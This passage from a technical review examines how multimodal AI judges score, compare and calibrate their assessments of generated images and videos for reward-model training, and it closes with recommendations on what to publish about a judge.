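Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. Switching to win rates reduced the dark drift but accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over ordinary scores. The other 5.1 points came with direct comparisons, which used a different reward model, so they may be partly due to a better judge.

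The training formula divides both scores and win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages end up with the same overall spread. This contradicts their explanation that win rates are safer because they vary more within a group. If a judge has to pick a winner between equally good images, its arbitrary choices still affect the training. Win rates do limit outliers. When eight images are ranked without ties, the largest advantage is 1.53, compared with the 2.65 that one unusual score can produce.

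Another remedy is to skip groups that contain little information. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), which trains an image editor, discards groups whose scores have a high mean and a low variance. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) removes training instructions that more than half of the candidate edits already carry out fully. Skipping groups avoids learning from noise, but a judge that bunches its scores will leave many prompts unused.

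Rising scores are also an unreliable sign of whether training is working. In *Stable-Layers* (2026), which trains a model to split images into layers, the judge's average score levelled off after about 100 steps while separate quality measures kept improving. Training needs the judge to distinguish the candidates within a group, so an audit should measure how well it does this. *EgoForge* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the scores of GPT-5.5, its training judge, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 videos. The videos came from 50 different conditions, so the judges may partly be agreeing on which conditions were easy. *EgoForge* also checks whether the judges pick the same best video within each condition, which is closer to what training requires.

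### What pairwise comparison costs

Scoring eight images takes eight calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. Wang and colleagues compared each pair only once, and this still raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

Running each pairwise comparison in both orders is worth the extra computation. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) found that every judge it tested favoured the image shown first. It trained one generator using comparisons in both orders and another using separate ratings of each image. According to an automatic scorer, the first generator's win rate against the original model was 10 percentage points higher than the second's, with a 95% interval from 6 to 14. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026)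 also uses both orders and allows its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to declare a tie, so the judge doesn't have to pick a winner when it finds no difference.

Some developers use pairs only to train the reward model. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this and then scores images one at a time, so that computation grows only in proportion to the size of the group. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) prefers absolute human scores even for training. It reports that they led to better images with fewer artefacts than human choices between pairs, and attributes this to the extra information in a score. Its evidence is a visual comparison of sample images. Both of its reward models score one image at a time in use, so the result doesn't show that direct comparison by a judge is worse.

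A pairwise judge can also be overconfident. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, had GPT-4o choose between two generated images using several rewordings of the same question. Their method works in four steps:

1. Sort a set of unlabelled images into groups by visual similarity.
2. Put every version of the question to the judge for a few pairs with known human choices.
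3. For each group of images, give more weight to the versions that predicted those choices well.
4. For a new pair, average the judge's probabilities using the weights for the groups its images most resemble.

The table shows the results with 10 prompts and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
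|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen at random | 66.7% | 0.260 |
| Best prompt on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 0.127 |
| Plain average of all prompts | 80.4% | 0.142 |
| Weights adapted to the image | 82.0% | 0.091 |

Choosing a good prompt provides almost all of the gain in accuracy. The full method mainly makes the judge's confidence more trustworthy, which is useful for sending uncertain pairs to people. The method needs ten calls per pair and access to the judge's probabilities, and the judge is still somewhat overconfident. On pairs where Slyman and colleagues assumed neither image was better, its average confidence was 70%, when it should have been 50%.

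Pairwise comparison doesn't measure whether the winner is good enough, even when the judge is perfect. If every candidate contains a serious error, the judge will still choose one of them. A developer who needs the best candidate to also meet a minimum standard can select it by comparison and then check it against a pass mark tested on human labels.

### Several narrow scores

A judge can give separate scores for specific qualities instead of one overall score. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) uses five when training an image editor, because strengths in some areas can hide a severe error in another in a single score. Averaging several scores also produces more possible values, which reduces ties.

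Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses even narrower questions, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a yes or no on each of one to five specific requirements per prompt. Its answers matched the majority of five people on 83% of 400 such questions. A judge giving yes-or-no answers can't cluster its scores in the middle of a scale, but it can still say yes too often, so wrong yeses and wrong noes need separate counts.

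Cao and colleagues let each judge help to choose its own questions. Their method, JudgeFit, first asks a judge to describe the physics errors it sees in some generated videos. A language model groups these descriptions into categories, and the judge rates the severity of each one. A regression on human ratings then shows which categories are uninformative, unstable or redundant. The language model proposes changes, and JudgeFit keeps a change only if it improves this objective:

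*J* = *ρ*(all categories) + [*ρ*(all categories) − *ρ*(their average)]

Here *ρ* is the rank correlation between the regression's predictions and the human ratings. The part in brackets rewards categories that contribute more than a general impression of how bad the video looks.

Cao and colleagues tested 16 models on 300 videos, spread evenly over the five human ratings. They used 200 to develop the categories and 100 to test them. The average correlation on the test videos was 0.239 with a fixed set of four categories, 0.274 with the judges' initial categories and 0.315 after refinement. All 16 judges improved over the fixed set, but with only 100 test videos, the smallest gains, such as 0.012 for MiMo-v2.5, could easily be due to chance.

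The experiment shows the value of choosing better categories. It doesn't test replacing one overall score with several, because the fixed set already had four narrow scores. The even spread of ratings probably makes all the correlations higher than they would be on a typical set of videos. JudgeFit needs human ratings for the development videos, and three repeated scores for every category of every video.

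A judge's strictness was unrelated to its agreement with people. The half of the judges that reported milder errors included both Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning and GLM-4.6V with reasoning, whose agreement scores were 0.422 and 0.163.

Cao and colleagues excluded two further models from these comparisons as unreliable. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave every video a severity of zero, and InternVL3-8B reported no errors in any video. Excluding them was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it removed the two most extreme cases of bunching, so looking only at the 16 remaining judges understates how common the problem is.

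### What to publish about a judge

The most useful thing to publish is the confusion matrix in numbers of items rather than percentages. On a five-point scale that is only 25 numbers, and readers can use them to work out the pass rate at any threshold, the spread ratio, the slope and the correlation. The full list is short:

- **The matrix with counts**, including the number of items without a usable score and any models left out because they gave every item the same score.
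- **Both overall score distributions**, for the judge and for the people, so that readers can see bunching or polarisation at a glance. These should come with the number of raters per item and an explanation of how the items were chosen.
- **The exact model version.** Landesberg gives the dated version of GPT-5, while a bare product name can cover several versions that score differently.
- **The complete prompt**, with the rubric and any sample scores, along with the decoding settings and the rule for extracting the score.
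- **Results within each question**, if the judge will choose between candidates or supply training rewards. Landesberg recommends reporting the correlation within prompts, the share of ties, how often the judge picks the best candidate, and how much of the possible improvement it achieves. A pooled matrix can't supply these figures because it doesn't record which answers competed with each other.
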